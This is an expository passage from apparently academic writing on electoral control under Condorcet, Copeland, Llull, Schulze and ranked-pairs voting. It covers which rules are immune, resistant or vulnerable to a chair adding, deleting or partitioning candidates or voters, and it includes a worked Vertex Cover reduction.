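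In Condorcet's 60-voter election, *b* beats *c* by 24 votes, *c* beats *a* by 10 and *a* beats *b* by 6. The Copeland rules elect all three. Under the Schulze rule, *b* wins because the chain from *b* through *c* to *a* has strength 10, while the chain from *a* to *b* has strength 6. Ranked pairs also elects *b*, by the same steps as Condorcet's rule. In the three-voter cycle, the margins are all equal, so the Schulze rule elects all three candidates and ranked pairs needs its fixed tie-breaking order to choose one.

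### Why a guaranteed single winner costs an immunity

If *c* drops out of the election with 60 voters, *a* beats *b* by 33 to 27, so both Schulze voting and ranked pairs elect *a*. Deleting a losing candidate has made the sole winner lose, which can't happen under Condorcet voting because it satisfies Unique-WARP.

No rule for ranked ballots can avoid this if it always elects exactly one candidate and, when only two are running, elects the one whom a majority prefers:

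1. Take the votes *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.
2. The rule elects exactly one of them. Suppose it is *a*.
3. Delete *b*. Only *a* and *c* remain, and *c* beats *a* by 2 to 1, so *c* wins.
4. If the rule elects *b* or *c* instead, the same argument works after deleting *c* or *a* respectively.

The rule is therefore not immune to destructive control by deleting candidates. It is also not immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because a chair who starts with only *a* and *c* can make *a* win by adding *b*.

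A rule that allows ties can keep both immunities in the unique-winner model. For example, the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and everybody otherwise does so, because a candidate wins alone exactly when it is the Condorcet winner. But in the co-winner model, any rule that always elects somebody and follows the majority between two candidates loses both immunities. In a three-candidate majority cycle, at least one candidate wins, perhaps with others. If the chair deletes the candidate whom that winner beats, the winner loses to the only remaining rival.

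Approval voting keeps its immunities although it always elects somebody, because approval ballots can't produce a cycle.

Copeland and Llull voting allow ties, but they lose the immunities in the unique-winner model too. Chavrimootoo and colleagues give a five-candidate election in which *p* beats *x*, *y* and *z*, each of those three beats *d*, and *d* beats *p*. Since *x*, *y* and *z* form a cycle, they have two points each, while *p* has three and *d* has one. If the chair deletes *x*, *y* and *z*, *d* beats *p* and wins. Every margin is three votes, so no single abstention would change any result.

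### Control under Copeland and Llull voting

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) classifies the whole Copeland family. No rule in the family is immune to any standard type of control. The results below hold in both winner models, and "partition" covers both ways of splitting the candidates.

| Kind of control | Condorcet | Llull (α = 1) | Copeland (α = ½) |
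|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, adding candidates up to a limit | Immune | Resistant | Resistant |
| Constructive, adding any number of candidates | Immune | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Constructive, deleting or partitioning candidates | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
| Destructive, adding candidates | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Destructive, deleting or partitioning candidates | Immune | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
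| Constructive, all voter control | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |
| Destructive, all voter control | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |

Copeland voting was the first natural rule with quickly computable winners shown to be resistant to every standard type of constructive control. In the paper that established this, Faliszewski and colleagues also repaired the 1992 proof that Condorcet voting is resistant to constructive control by deleting voters. The original proof was invalid because it used voters with tied preferences, which the model does not allow.

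The value of a tie, α, matters in only one row. Every α strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same labels as ½, and α = 0 gives the same labels as α = 1. When α is 0 or 1, a newcomer who gives *p* any points gives *p* a full point, the most that anyone can gain from a newcomer. No such newcomer improves an existing rival's position relative to *p*, so the chair can add them all at once. The only danger is that a newcomer overtakes *p*, so the chair removes any who do and repeats this until *p* wins or clearly can't.

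With α = ½, a newcomer who ties with *p* gives *p* half a point, while a rival who beats the newcomer gains a full point. Adding newcomers can help *p* against some rivals and hurt *p* against others. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to encode Vertex Cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some *k* nodes of a network touch all its links. Each node becomes a possible newcomer who ties with *p*, and each link becomes a rival. That rival loses to the newcomers for the link's two ends and ties with the other newcomers. A further rival *r* beats every newcomer.

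For a triangle with points 1, 2 and 3, and with *k* = 2, the construction can be scaled so that *p* starts with 10 points, *r* with 9 and each link with 10½.

| Newcomers | *p* | *r* | Highest-scoring link | Does *p* win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 10½ | No |
| 1 | 10½ | 10 | 11 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | Yes, in a tie |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 11½ | 12 | 11 | No |

If only point 1 joins the election, the link between points 2 and 3 stays ahead of *p*. If all three points join, *r* overtakes *p*. So *p* wins exactly when the newcomers touch every link and there are at most two of them. If a tie were worth a full point, *r* would no longer limit the number of newcomers. If a tie were worth nothing, *p* would gain nothing from the newcomers and couldn't catch up with the links they touch.

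Destructive control by adding or deleting candidates is computationally easy for every α, because a Copeland score is the sum of a candidate's results in separate head-to-head contests. To stop *p* by adding candidates, the chair considers each possible rival in turn and adds the newcomers who give that rival the largest gain over *p*.

### Which control problems coincide

In 2026, Chavrimootoo and colleagues found that 16 of the 322 comparable pairs of control problems coincide under Copeland, Llull and Schulze voting, meaning that the two problems have the same answer in every election. Seven of these pairs coincide under every voting rule. The other nine arise because six destructive problems about splitting the candidates all coincide under these three rules, as they do under approval voting.

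In all six, the chair can succeed exactly when *p* is not the Condorcet winner of the whole election. No split can stop a Condorcet winner. If *p* is not one, some rival *q* beats or ties with *p*. If *q* beats *p*, a first round between just these two eliminates *p*. If no rival beats *p*, then for the Schulze rule under ties-promote, the chair can send *q* straight to the final and put everyone else in the first round. Any other first-round winner also ties with *p* head-to-head, so *p* ties with every opponent in the final and can't win alone.

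Under ranked pairs, as under Condorcet voting, neither the winner model nor the tie rule makes any difference. Ranked pairs has 62 coinciding pairs and Condorcet voting has 78, counting the ten pairs for adding and deleting. The 16 extra pairs come from constructive partition and run-off partition of candidates, which are the same problem under Condorcet voting but not under ranked pairs. Under Llull voting with ties-eliminate, a chair who can elect *p* by run-off partition can also do so by partition, but not necessarily the reverse.

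### What the fallback costs

The four fallback rules protect a Condorcet winner against deletions and splits of the candidates just as Condorcet voting does, because a Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains. They do not protect other winners in this way. If *p* wins alone but loses to *q* head-to-head, a chair who can delete enough candidates can remove everyone except these two, and *q* then wins. The rules therefore lose immunity to deletion only in elections where Condorcet voting would elect nobody.

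The loss of immunity to control by adding candidates also affects elections that start with a Condorcet winner, because the chair can add a candidate who creates a cycle. Suppose three voters rank *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, but only *a* and *c* are running, so *c* wins. If *b* enters, Condorcet voting elects nobody, while a rule that resolves the cycle in *a*'s favour elects *a*. Adding *b* stops *c* from winning in both cases, but the rule that resolves the cycle also lets the chair choose who benefits.

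How much this matters depends on how easily a chair can find such a spoiler. Cycles are rare in political elections. A chair who picks the newcomers doesn't have to wait for one to arise by chance, but the voters must still have cyclic preferences over the three candidates, which is also rare in national electorates. A chair can find a spoiler more easily in a small committee with many options.

In return, the fallback makes destructive control by adding or deleting voters NP-complete under Copeland and Llull voting, whereas under Condorcet voting the chair only has to erase the targeted candidate's narrowest lead over a rival. The protection from NP-completeness is less secure than the immunities, which hold in every election. Faliszewski and colleagues found fast algorithms for many of the hard problems when there are few candidates or few voters. When preferences are single-peaked, Llull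 voting elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners, so the results of Brandt and colleagues apply to it, and constructive control by adding, deleting or partitioning voters takes polynomial time.
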